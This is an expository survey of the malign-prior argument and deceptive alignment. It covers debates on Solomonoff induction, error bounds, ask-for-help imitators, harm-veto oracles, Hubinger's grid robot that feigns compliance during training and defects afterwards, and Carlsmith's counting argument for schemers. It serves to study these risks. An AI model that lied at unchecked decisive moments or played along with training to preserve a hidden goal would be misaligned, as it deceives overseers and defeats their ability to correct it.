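Cohen's main objection is that the inhabitants could not know how to affect the program's output. The machine that runs their universe computes on work tapes and prints on a separate tape that it cannot read. Its printing rules are independent of the rules that govern the simulated world, so nothing in that world is evidence about what the machine prints. In his example, a machine with ten internal states has 80 situations in which it might print 0, print 1 or print nothing. That allows 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, possible sets of printing rules, and the inhabitants have no basis for choosing among them, however intelligent they are. Cohen also thinks a false prediction would be suicidal, because nobody would keep running a simulation that had stopped matching the data.

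In the discussion below the post, Christiano replied that the direct hypothesis faces the same problem, because only a tiny fraction of printing rules would reproduce the bits from one particular camera on Earth. The civilisation only has to cover a larger fraction of these rules, and it can try many places at once. It could control the most energetic events in its universe, arrange matter in clumps the size of stars, or fill space with cameras. He conceded that an early camera on Earth has some advantages, but he thought they were small. It comes sooner in history, and a rule that searches for interesting structures has fewer others to choose from.

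Christiano also suggested that the civilisation could decide at random whether to make the attempt. If it tries with probability 1 percent, it loses only about 7 bits. Cohen objected that Christiano substitutes a few bits of randomness for what a sensible agent would do at every step, until the agents' goals explain very little of the result.

Christiano's reply answers the objection about ignorance, because the inhabitants can cover more printing rules than the camera does without ever learning which rule applies. It is much less clear that they would want to try, and the two did not reach agreement on this.

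### A world and its simulations

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) describes a slightly different form of attack. A world called Predictoria uses the prior, and a world called Adversaria simulates Predictoria. The people of Predictoria worry that they may be in one of these simulations, and that their simulators will interfere after an important decision. If the prior gives this possibility enough weight, Adversaria can influence their decisions.

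Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who assumes for simplicity that both worlds have the same laws of physics. We can write K(A | B) for the length of the shortest program that produces A when given B. The hypotheses then have the following lengths:

real Predictoria = K(laws) + K(initial state of Predictoria | laws) + address of Predictoria,

simulated Predictoria = K(laws) + K(initial state of Adversaria | laws) + address of the simulation.

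Adversaria's computers and its reasons for using them add no separate term, because they develop from its initial state. If the other terms are about equal, each simulation has roughly as much weight as the real Predictoria. Wei Dai supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, so together they would have far more weight. He also has to assume that civilisations like Predictoria fairly often turn into ones like Adversaria.

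The number of simulations matters less than it seems. Picking out one of a trillion simulations takes about 40 bits. If the address of the whole group takes m bits, each simulation's address takes about m + 40, and their combined prior weight is no more than that of a single simulation with an address of m bits. A reply in the comments under Wyeth's post makes a similar point. Adversaria therefore needs a location that is easy to describe more than a huge number of simulations.

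Wyeth thinks the question comes down to whether it takes more bits to describe Adversaria's laws or to locate the right planet in Predictoria. He once rejected the argument because Adversaria has to specify that planet too. But Adversaria only cares about decision makers, so it can ignore every place without life. Solomonoff's prior does not assume that its data come from a computer or a living being. They could come from the inside of a star, and ruling this out costs bits. Wyeth doesn't know whether this saving is large enough, but he now accepts that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed". It still requires a great deal of both worlds:

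| World | Requirement | Why the argument needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaria | Simple, computable laws | Each extra bit halves its weight |
| Adversaria | Intelligent life that evolves | Writing intelligence into the program would take more bits than locating the predictor |
| Adversaria | Life that appears fairly early | A very late time may take many bits to specify |
| Adversaria | A strong wish to influence other worlds | Otherwise nobody would pay for the simulations |
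| Adversaria | Plenty of computing power | It has to run the simulations |
| Adversaria | Coordination with similar worlds, if there are any | Their efforts might conflict |
| Predictoria | Computable and preferably simple laws | Otherwise Adversaria needs far more simulations |
| Predictoria | An ability to reason about Adversaria | It can only respond to wishes that it can estimate |

Wyeth credits Abram Demski with the point about late times. Xu had assumed that the program could use a large number that is easy to specify. 10¹⁰⁰ is such a number, but picking out an arbitrary step before it takes about 332 bits. A civilisation that has to act at a particular late time might therefore lose much more than Xu's estimated gains.

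Even if all these conditions hold, Adversaria should lose weight over time. If it interferes after decisive moments, each one that passes without interference is evidence against it. Wei Dai suggests that Adversaria could stop the simulations in which it has interfered and start new ones from the real, undisturbed history. Wyeth answers that the moments when Adversaria interferes must have short descriptions. There are fewer than 2ᵏ descriptions shorter than k bits, so such moments eventually become rare, and Predictoria should learn that it is not in that kind of simulation. But this could take many years, and until then fear of Adversaria could still affect important decisions. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

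### Rival manipulators

If many civilisations try to influence the same decision, their efforts might cancel out, because some would push it one way and some the other. They could foresee this and decide not to try.

Xu replies that the civilisations are unlikely to have equal influence. A universe whose description is 10 bits shorter than another's has about 1,000 times as much weight, so one simple universe might dominate. Civilisations with different values may also care about different decisions. If 100 of them did have equal influence over one decision, each could act with a 1 percent probability and expect a hundredth of the benefit. They might even bargain without communicating, by working out what the others would agree to. Wyeth is less sure that this would work, because it may be very hard for the civilisations to reason about one another.

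Even perfect cancellation would not give accurate forecasts. Suppose the true probability of an event is 95 percent and manipulators control 99 percent of the weight. If half of their weight predicts the event with certainty and the other half rules it out, the learner forecasts about 50 percent. This error harms the people who rely on the forecast, even though no civilisation has gained anything on balance.

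### The same problem without program lengths

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, tells a story that doesn't involve calculating program lengths. Humanity has a dispute with an alien civilisation and consults an oracle, a superintelligent system that honestly predicts what people will observe. They ask whether their president will approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and whether the president will approve if they give in to the aliens' demands.

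On the ordinary evidence, war would turn out better. But the oracle reasons that advanced civilisations could easily run millions of short simulations of an oracle facing an important question, so it is probably in one of them. The simulators would want to influence real oracles, and could do so by making the simulated president approve only when the oracle gives the advice they want. The oracle estimates that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, so it predicts that the president will approve of surrender.

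Matolcsi says this is the same argument as the one about Solomonoff's prior, except that it counts simulations instead of weighting them by description length. Counting doesn't work in an infinite universe, because there are infinitely many of everything. One then needs some weighting, and description length is one candidate. This makes the argument more general but no more certain, because nobody knows how many simulations of this kind exist, if any, or what their creators want.

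Matolcsi's oracle has no hidden goal and honestly reports what it expects people to observe, whereas in Christiano's version the goal belongs to agents inside one of the learner's hypotheses. This difference matters for Hubinger's argument because an honest predictor could give harmful advice of this kind even if nobody had trained a malign model.

Matolcsi traces the problem partly to asking the oracle for probabilities. People usually want to know which decision will do the most good, and decisions have larger consequences in the real world than in a brief simulation. Suppose there is a 99.9 percent chance of being in a simulation, but a million times as much is at stake in the real world. The real world then counts for 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, compared with 0.999 for the simulation, so someone who weighs the stakes would act almost exactly as if the simulation did not exist.

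A reviewer of Xu's post on the forum agrees that Solomonoff's prior is not essential. The reviewer argues that a learner is vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, can reason well about other possible universes, and forms hypotheses directly about its own observations. Such a learner must explain both how the world works and why it sees the world from one particular place. A simple explanation for its point of view is that somebody is simulating it. Another commenter replied that abstract hypotheticals rarely outweigh what people see in front of them, and that no argument about simulations would persuade the commenter to harm a family member. The reviewer answered that people do act against their intuitions when they believe that a god will send them to heaven or hell.

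### Could anyone attack an uncomputable prior?

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior, and nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), thinks this undermines the whole argument. A civilisation inside a computable universe cannot calculate the prior either, or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. It can only study people who use a computable procedure that resembles the prior. But a practical procedure would have to favour programs that run quickly, so it would give little weight to a program that simulates an entire universe before making its first prediction. The civilisation would therefore have little influence on the procedures it can study, even though it can influence the ideal prior.

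The civilisation may also be too slow to find out how its own message will affect a learner. It might simulate that learner, which in turn simulates the civilisation. Each layer also has to simulate irrelevant things such as distant galaxies, so the inner copy lags further and further behind. By the time the civilisation sees the simulated learner read its message, the moment to write it may have passed.

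A commenter answered that one can influence a process without simulating it exactly. For example, an expert on a government panel of ten can guess how the government will decide whom to trust without creating a copy of the government. The commenter added that theorists often study an ideal case and adjust for the differences later. nostalgebraist accepts this for some idealisations but doubts that it works here, where each approximation may contain rougher ones. Computable approximations also need not converge, as Neth points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), so a message that works on one may fail on another.

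Charlie Steiner has tried to estimate the lengths of both kinds of program. He had expected the prior to be mostly harmless, because the complicated worlds that someone might target seemed to far outnumber the simple worlds whose inhabitants could target them. After making estimates that he admits are wild, he concluded instead that the prior is malign but that this is not a big deal. Matolcsi also thinks the argument probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least for some time. He expects the problems with building a truthful oracle and relying on its predictions to be more ordinary ones.

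### From programs to neural networks

Christiano nonetheless thinks that something similar could happen in practice, because a large neural network can also represent a very broad range of hypotheses. A feedforward network could not contain the civilisation, because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each answer, which is far too little to simulate the history of a universe. We can therefore learn very little about neural networks from Xu's byte counts or the dispute about output channels.

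The general argument about indirect prediction could still apply to a network. A network that has to answer questions in ordinary language might learn to do so directly, or it might contain an agent that reasons about how people use language. The condition a + b < d has a counterpart here, but its terms measure how hard something is for the architecture and training algorithm to find, instead of its length in bits. Nobody has measured these terms for a network. In 2020 Christiano said it was unclear how serious the problem was in practice, though he saw a reasonable chance that it would cause trouble.

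## Do bounds on prediction error rule out malign hypotheses?

Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to malign hypotheses, but the total error of its forecasts exceeds that of the true distribution's forecasts by at most a fixed amount, however much data arrive. A predictor that often made misleading forecasts would exceed this bound, so the bound seems to limit malign hypotheses to very little influence on the forecasts.

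### A fixed budget for error

The guarantee is about *log loss*, which charges a forecaster −log₂ q bits when something happens to which it gave probability q. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/1000 costs about 10 bits, and certainty costs nothing. Let μ be the true distribution and K the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. That program is part of the mixture, so for every data sequence x the prior M satisfies

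M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ μ(x), and therefore −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K.

M(x) is the product of the probabilities the learner assigned to each successive symbol in the sequence x, so −log₂ M(x) is the learner's total log loss. This exceeds the total loss of the true distribution by at most K bits, however long the sequence. If K is 1,000, the excess averages at most a millionth of a bit per forecast across a billion forecasts.

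In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) proves a version of this for a learner that receives inputs and predicts their labels. The proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so it covers distribution shift as well as i.i.d. data. He also derives bounds for learners that a computer could run. One such learner uses only programs within fixed limits on length, time and memory. The true process may exceed the time limit, but for every program within the limits, the learner's expected total loss is at most that program's loss plus the program's length in bits.

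Another of his bounds applies to a Bayesian neural network that starts with a uniform prior over a box in parameter space. Take any setting w of the parameters, and let V be the share of the box in which the network's log-probabilities stay within r bits of those at w, on every possible input. Then over N examples,

expected total loss ≤ expected loss of w + log₂(1/V) + Nr.

A function's volume in parameter space therefore plays the role that program length plays in Solomonoff's prior. V includes only parameters that agree with the function on every input, so it is smaller than the volume in singular learning theory, which includes parameters that agree with it on average. The stricter requirement weakens the bound but lets Bushnaq drop the i.i.d. assumption.

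None of these bounds determines when the errors will happen. Suppose the data follow one pattern for the first million examples and another afterwards. A 400-bit program describes the first pattern, and a 1,000-bit program describes the whole process, including the change. The learner might lose 400 bits early on, predict almost perfectly until the millionth example, and then lose another 600.

### Feedback on important decisions

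John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the guarantee showed that something was wrong with the malign-prior argument. In a review of Xu's post, he argued that with enough data, no computable predictor does better than Solomonoff's prior in any computable world. In his view, agents inside the hypotheses can use their influence only by predicting something false, and their hypotheses lose weight when they do. If people train the learner on enough data before using its output, the malign agents should have lost their influence. He noted that nobody can compute how much data would be enough.

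Wentworth made an exception for worlds that contain a learner using Solomonoff's prior or that react to its forecasts. The guarantee requires a computable world, and these worlds may not be computable because the prior isn't. For example, someone could use a second copy of the learner to find out what the first will predict, and then make the opposite happen. Real forecasts do influence the world, so Wentworth didn't dismiss the danger entirely. He attributed it to the more general problem that predictors are part of the world they predict, and he expected a solution to that problem to remove malign agents as well.

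Christiano replied that malign behaviour requires only that the learner never gets feedback on some important decisions and that the malign agents can recognise those decisions. The agents can then predict honestly everywhere else. He didn't see how a better treatment of predictors that are part of the world they predict would help with this.

However, Christiano agreed that it doesn't matter whether the prior is malign if people get feedback on every important decision and still have time to recover from a catastrophe afterwards. He also thought the problem unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, because it arises only when a learner is much weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses. He argued that a learner that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is making terrible use of its computing power, which its designers would want to avoid anyway. Another participant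 objected that the learner might work out what the agents would do by reasoning about them, without running them. Christiano agreed that this would be less wasteful but still considered it a bad way to learn about the world.

Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback but interpreted it more broadly. He wrote that people need to be able to tell which answer is right in any class of cases that a hypothesis could recognise, because they could then include such cases in the training data. A further comment pointed out that they also have to find the cases in time, because learning the right answer afterwards is no use if a single wrong answer is catastrophic.

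### What a lie costs

Suppose the malign hypotheses together start with 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight of the true hypothesis and, for simplicity, all make their false predictions at the same moments. Each time, they assign probability 1/1,000 to the actual outcome, while the true hypothesis assigns it almost 1. If the learner sees the outcome, the malign hypotheses' weight relative to the true hypothesis falls by a factor of about 1,000.

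| Lies already checked | Malign weight relative to the truth | Learner's probability for the correct outcome at the next lie | Cost of that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,050,000 | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |
| 1 | 1,050 | 0.002 | 9.0 bits |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 1.0 bit |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.002 bits |

The total is about 20 bits, which is what the bound allows if the truth starts with a weight of about 2⁻²⁰. Two false predictions, once checked, reduce the malign hypotheses to the same weight as the truth, and a third nearly eliminates them. But by then the learner has made two confident and badly wrong forecasts, which could be the only two that mattered. Log loss doesn't depend on how people use a forecast. If the truth takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound allows about 100 such errors.

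A bound on prediction error doesn't limit deliberately false forecasts that are never checked. If the learner doesn't see the outcome, the weights stay the same and the forecast isn't counted in the sum that the bound limits. For example, a forecast of what would happen if people took some option would go unchecked if they then decided against it.

In 2025, two commenters under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about whether such bounds exclude learned optimisers. One defended a cut-off version of Solomonoff's prior, much like the computable one that Bushnaq analyses. The other asked how anyone could know that a predictor based on it would generalise well and have no goals of its own. The first replied, "Because we have the prediction error bounds."

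The sceptic thought the bounds were too weak to rule out malign hypotheses, because a learned optimiser could wait for any length of time before making a useful false prediction, or make false predictions only about options that people were unlikely to choose. The sceptic offered perhaps 400 dollars for a post explaining why the bounds rule this out. The defender replied that the bound covers the total expected error the predictor will ever make. The sceptic already knew this and answered that learned optimisers also predict very well on average, so they stay well below the bound.

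The bound limits how much a malign hypothesis can mislead a learner that sees the outcomes, and the limit depends on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The sceptic was right that this does not prevent the malign hypothesis from misleading the learner at the worst possible moment. The defender also acknowledged that the bound assumes programs can only output predictions, whereas a program on a real computer might try to interfere with the hardware.

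### Averaging or picking a favourite

The bounds so far apply to a learner that averages the forecasts of all its hypotheses. Many practical methods use only one hypothesis, and their worst case is far worse. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses with equal weights, all making definite predictions, and one of them is true. If a learner follows the weighted majority, each mistake rules out hypotheses holding at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis always keeps its 1/1,024, so the learner can make at most ten mistakes.

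Suppose the learner uses only the most probable hypothesis and breaks ties by choosing whichever comes first on a list that ends with the truth. On the first question only the first hypothesis is wrong, on the second question only the second, and so on, so the learner makes 1,023 mistakes. On the same questions, a learner that averages over the hypotheses always gives the right answer at least a 50 percent chance, and its total log loss is exactly 10 bits.

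More generally, if the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the worst-case number of mistakes is about log₂(1/w) when predicting with the weighted majority and 1/w when predicting with the single most probable hypothesis. For w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that means 100 mistakes compared with about 10³⁰. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that error bounds for the two methods usually differ in this way.

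Cohen considers this worst case absurd as a description of early learning. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the paper, he suggested imagining that the first observation is a paragraph of text. At least half of the hypotheses that start with more weight than the truth would have predicted something else, so the number of rivals would fall very quickly. The slow phase would begin, if at all, when the remaining rivals could all predict correctly but each deliberately erred at a different time. Christiano thought this phase must begin eventually if malign hypotheses are a real concern.

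Averaging protects a learner well against such scattered false predictions, because the other hypotheses outweigh each malign one. It does not protect against malign hypotheses that have most of the weight and make false predictions at the same time, as in the table. The true hypothesis disagrees, but has too little weight to change the average. A more cautious learner could treat this disagreement as a warning.

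### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues designed such a learner. It must imitate a person, the *demonstrator*, by choosing actions with the same probabilities as she would. Each action may change what happens next, and the environment never resets, so the data are not i.i.d. and a mistake may have permanent effects. At every step the imitator can either act or leave the choice to the demonstrator.

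The imitator keeps a weight for each model of the demonstrator and updates the weights only when the demonstrator has chosen an action. It then forms a *top set* of models to take seriously. A model is in this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05, the set contains the first three models.

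The imitator performs each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks with the remaining probability. If one model gives "left" and "right" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 each, the imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. If the true model gives probability 1 to the demonstrator doing something safe and a malign model gives probability 1 to her doing something catastrophic, both minimums are zero and the imitator always asks.

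So as long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Malign models can't make it do anything she would never do, even if they have a million times as much weight as the true model, but they can make it query her often.

The main assumption is that one of the imitator's models describes the demonstrator exactly. If that model has prior weight w, then

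probability that it is always in the top set ≥ 1 − α/w.

With w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, this is 99 percent. If qₜ is the probability of asking at step t and there are A possible actions, then

expected value of Σ qₜ³ ≤ s, where s = A(24/w + 12)/α³.

The imitator may go on asking forever, but ever more rarely, because otherwise the sum would be infinite.

The main theorem concerns bad events. It also assumes that an action has the same effects whoever chooses it. Suppose that an event would happen within t steps with probability b if the demonstrator made every choice. Leaving out a smaller term, the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model remains in the top set is at most about

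t²s / (log(t²s / 27b))³.

This tends to zero as b does, so events that are sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator are also unlikely under the imitator. The bound holds however bad the event is.

But "sufficiently" is a very strong condition. With two actions and the values of w and α above, s is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Even for a single step, the bound falls below 1 only when the logarithm of 1/b exceeds about 3.6 million. The theorem therefore shows that this kind of safety is possible in principle, but it gives no useful figure for any real system. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the bounds can be tightened. They also acknowledge that a computer model of a person will never be exact, and that setting α requires an estimate of w, which they can give no general guidance on making.

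Their toy example did far better than the theorem requires. A travel agent tells a restaurant team what each of three clients wants, using four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She varies her answers at random with fixed probabilities, and a client leaves once the recommendations clearly don't match those probabilities. The imitator had 531,441 models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client left. If the models start with equal weights, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ here. But none of the models was malign, so the example doesn't test the case that matters for Hubinger's argument.

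### How many questions?

Christiano described a case in which any learner of this kind must ask very often. There are N equally likely hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On every decision, at least one false hypothesis disagrees with the true one, and the learner cannot tell which is right, so it has to ask about all N decisions. The number of questions therefore grows as one over the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Christiano estimated that this weight is probably less than 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴ for a model of a human, which would make the approach hopeless.

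Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning, replied with an algorithm that needs far fewer questions if malign hypotheses are rare. In her simplified version, there are two answers, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis makes definite predictions. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and the learner discards every hypothesis with a lower weight. The malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε. She also assumes that asking is always safe, and that any predictor without malign hypotheses is safe.

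Let p₀ be the total prior weight of the hypotheses that have made no mistakes so far and now predict 0, and let p₁ be the same for 1. The learner answers 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε or if no mistake-free hypothesis predicts 1. It answers 1 if p₁ > p₀ + ε or if no mistake-free hypothesis predicts 0. Otherwise it asks.

An answer of 0 is safe because, even if all the malign weight is on that side, 0 would still win without it. To count the questions, suppose first that the remaining weight is much larger than ε. The learner asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each reply eliminates about half of the weight, and after about log₂(1/ε) questions the remaining weight is close to ε. From then on, each question still eliminates at least one hypothesis, because the learner asks only if both sides have some weight. Every hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, so no more than about ε/δ of them are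 left. The total is roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

The first term is harmless. If ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it amounts to 1,000 questions. The second term depends on how much more weight the malign hypotheses have than the truth, and it doubles with every extra bit:

| Malign advantage in bits | ε/δ | Time to answer at one question per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | about 1 million | 12 days |
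| 40 | about 1 trillion | 35,000 years |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years |

Christiano accepted that Kosoy's algorithm settles how many questions are needed when the learner is Bayesian and the person always answers a given question the same way. For people whose answers vary, he expected the second term to become (ε/δ)². He considered the size of ε/δ one of the big open problems for this approach, and thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He believed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, shared this view. Christiano reasoned that a model of a person might take a trillion bits to describe, and 100 bits is only one ten-billionth of that. He thought it would be surprising if the shortest intended model and the shortest malign one differed in length by less than 100 bits.

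Much depends on whether betrayal makes a program longer. Cohen's best estimate was that it does, which would make the intended model shorter than a malign one. Christiano replied that a short program can write out a long program and run it, so a malign model may be shorter than the honest one it contains. Kosoy at first argued that a very large ε/δ would mean that we live in a malign simulation, in which case we would have worse problems than AI. She later withdrew this argument and proposed changing the prior instead.

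If Cohen is right, one could use the shortest model without asking for help, but if Christiano is right, people could never answer all the questions. The method is therefore most useful if the malign advantage is between about 0 and 30 bits, and there is no particular reason to expect that it is.

Cohen doubted that people would need to ask the full number of questions, even if malign hypotheses had a large advantage. That would require each malign hypothesis to lie at a different moment, because a single question eliminates all those that lie at the same moment. Some moments offer much more influence than others, so many hypotheses would choose the same ones. None would benefit from sacrificing itself to exhaust people's patience. Christiano answered that if people can ask about a billion moments and there are two billion competent malign models, there must still be some good opportunities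 to lie when people would probably not ask. He added that an advantage of 100 bits means that about 2¹⁰⁰ malign models are shorter than the intended one, because one can append arbitrary bits to the shortest. However, these extra models help the malign side only if the appended bits change when they lie, since otherwise they are copies that a single question eliminates.

Hubinger suggested that the malign models might cooperate by predicting accurately until the true model had dropped out of the top set, and then all giving false predictions at once. This is unlikely to work against Cohen and colleagues' learner if α is small enough, because the true model then almost certainly stays in the set. A problem Kosoy raised about her own assumptions seems harder to dismiss. A series of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from some harmless hypothesis, because no single hypothesis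 need have produced the whole series.

Asking for help removes one of Christiano's conditions for malign behaviour, because people give feedback on a disputed decision before anyone acts on it. But this works only if somebody knows the answer. It therefore works for predicting what a demonstrator would do, since she can always say, but not for predicting what will happen in ten years, which nobody knows.

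### Blocking actions that might be harmful

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement between hypotheses to veto actions. The learner has a set of hypotheses about the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The true hypothesis is unknown, so the aim is to find an upper limit on the probability of harm it gives. As before, the true hypothesis must have some prior weight.

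They treat i.i.d. data separately. There, a theory is a single distribution from which every observation comes, and no two theories may be the same distribution. With probability 1, the posterior weight of the true theory then approaches 1, so after some finite number of observations it has more weight than any other. From that point on, one can choose the theory that maximises

posterior weight × probability of harm,

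and its harm probability will be at least as high as the true one. The reason is simple. If the chosen theory has no more weight than the truth but its product is at least as large, its harm probability must be at least as large too.

The result doesn't specify how many observations are needed, and malign theories could make the number very large. Suppose a malign theory makes the same predictions as the truth except on a kind of input that occurs once in a billion observations, where it gives probability 1/1000 to what actually happens. It then loses an average of about 10⁻⁸ bits per observation relative to the truth. If it starts 20 bits ahead, the truth will take around two billion observations to catch up. Held-out tests have the same difficulty with rare failures.

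No amount of data will separate two theories that agree about everything the learner observes and differ only about harm it never observes. This is Christiano's case of decisions without feedback. The i.i.d. result also excludes a theory that predicts honestly for ten million steps and then changes, because such a theory isn't a single fixed distribution.

For data that are not i.i.d., theories can depend on the whole history, and the posterior weight of the truth need not approach 1. But with probability at least 1 − η, it never falls below η times its prior weight. Bengio and colleagues combine this with the same kind of top set that the imitator uses. If α is less than η times the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − η,

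true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the top set,

at every step and for every action.

This bound holds even if most theories in the top set are malign. They can't get a dangerous action approved by classifying it as safe, because the true theory is also in the set and its prediction of harm counts. They can still block a safe action by classifying it as dangerous, which makes the system less useful, just as malign theories make the imitator ask a large number of questions. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem even without malign theories, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful.

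They apply the same reasoning to an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory might predict real harm and another only recorded harm. While the record is accurate, both theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. With a small enough α, both probably remain in the top set. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harmful, the veto could prevent the first attempt to tamper.

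In their experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, which followed one of 1,024 possible rules. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a threshold. With α close to 0, the veto blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent with α close to 1, when the veto rarely blocked anything. At intermediate values, the veto performed about as well as a simpler one based on the average harm probability over all theories, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The experiment included no theories designed to mislead, for which taking the maximum should have the greatest advantage over averaging.

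With 1,024 rules, a computer can update every weight exactly. This is impossible for realistic theories of the world, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior. The guarantee would then depend on that network's errors, and they ask how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit those errors.

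## Would gradient descent find such a predictor?

The bounds on prediction error are strongest for a learner that averages over many hypotheses, but training a neural network normally produces a single set of parameters, so there is nothing to average. If malign hypotheses have 1 percent of a Bayesian learner's weight, they influence every forecast slightly, and the other 99 percent can outweigh them. If training instead has a 1 percent chance of producing a malign network, most developers will get a benign one, but the rest will get a malign predictor with no other hypotheses to outweigh it.

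A network's limited computation rules out a simulated civilisation but may leave room for a compact reasoner with a goal. Gradient descent would still have to reach that reasoner in small steps, and in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that a local search can miss an excellent algorithm if all the similar ones perform badly. This could make learned optimisers hard to find, because an optimisation algorithm may not improve the network's answers until a large part of it is in place.

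### When does it pay to search?

Gradient descent can work out good answers in advance, by tuning rules of thumb, or it can produce a model that searches for a good answer to each new input. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a toy model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training supplies P bits in total. Building a search that adds x bits in every situation uses up f(x) of them, and training spreads the rest evenly. Each situation then gets

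(P − f(x))/N + x bits, compared with P/N without the search.

So the search is worthwhile if N is greater than f(x)/x. For example, if a search is worth 20 bits in each situation and takes 10,000 bits to build, it is worthwhile when there are more than 500 situations. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions, but it fits some familiar cases. A few simple rules solve noughts and crosses, whereas chess has far too many positions for rules of thumb to cover well.

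A preference for short descriptions also favours search. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more bits than a general procedure for solving mazes, so a learner that favours short programs might find the general procedure even if it has seen only one maze. Predicting people may also favour search, because people make plans, and a model that can represent planning might reuse the same machinery to plan. A penalty on running time discourages search, since it favours rules that training has worked out beforehand.

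I.i.d. sampling does not remove any of these pressures, because it fixes the distribution without limiting its variety. A random web page may contain a chess game, a proof or a negotiation.

### When would an optimiser deceive?

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deception with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Only the first two of five episodes are training. If the robot goes to B during training, gradient descent changes it so that it always goes to A afterwards, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that understands this can therefore reach B more often by going to A during training.

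They give three conditions for such behaviour. The right-hand column below applies them to supervised learning on i.i.d. data.

| Condition | Supervised learning on i.i.d. data |
|---|---|
| The model's objective extends across parameter updates | Training doesn't encourage this, because it scores each answer separately and no answer affects later examples. It doesn't penalise it either, unless the answers get worse. |
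| The model can work out what training selects for | This depends on the content. Pictures of digits contain no clue, but text from the web describes how companies train models. |
| The model expects the threat of modification to end | Training usually does end. I.i.d. data make it harder to tell when. |

The first condition is probably the hardest to meet. Hubinger and colleagues think such an objective is most likely when good performance requires it, for instance when actions in one episode permanently affect later ones. Predicting labels doesn't require such an objective, so it would have to arise as a by-product.

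I.i.d. data do not rule out the third condition, because a model can gamble. Suppose the robot can't tell which episode it is in and goes to B with probability p each time. The expected number of visits to B is

p + (1 − p)p + 3p(1 − p)² = 5p − 7p² + 3p³,

which is greatest when p is 5/9, or about 0.56. (Hubinger and colleagues give about 0.61.) This gamble gets through both training episodes only about one time in five. With a longer training run, the robot would have to defect much more rarely, like Kokotajlo's policy.

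Even if a model meets all three conditions, training might correct its objective before it learns to deceive. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a capable model could learn about the training objective from its inputs faster than gradient descent could adjust its goal. Once the model cooperates fully, its goal no longer affects its answers, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change. They expect the goal to "crystallise" at that point. But the goal might still drift if nothing in training holds it in place, which would make deception a poor way for the model to protect it.

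### Counting schemers

The best-known argument that training would favour such models relies on the number of goals that lead to deception. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls a model a *schemer* if it understands its training and performs well in it to gain power later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. An honest model has to value gold coins, or something very closely correlated with them. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because any of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins until training ends. There are therefore more schemers than honest models that perform well, so training will probably produce a schemer.

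Carlsmith relies on a loose version of this argument, which he calls hazy. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a strong reason to think training would avoid it. He does not accept the strict version, which assumes that training is equally likely to select each individual model. By analogy, even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it.

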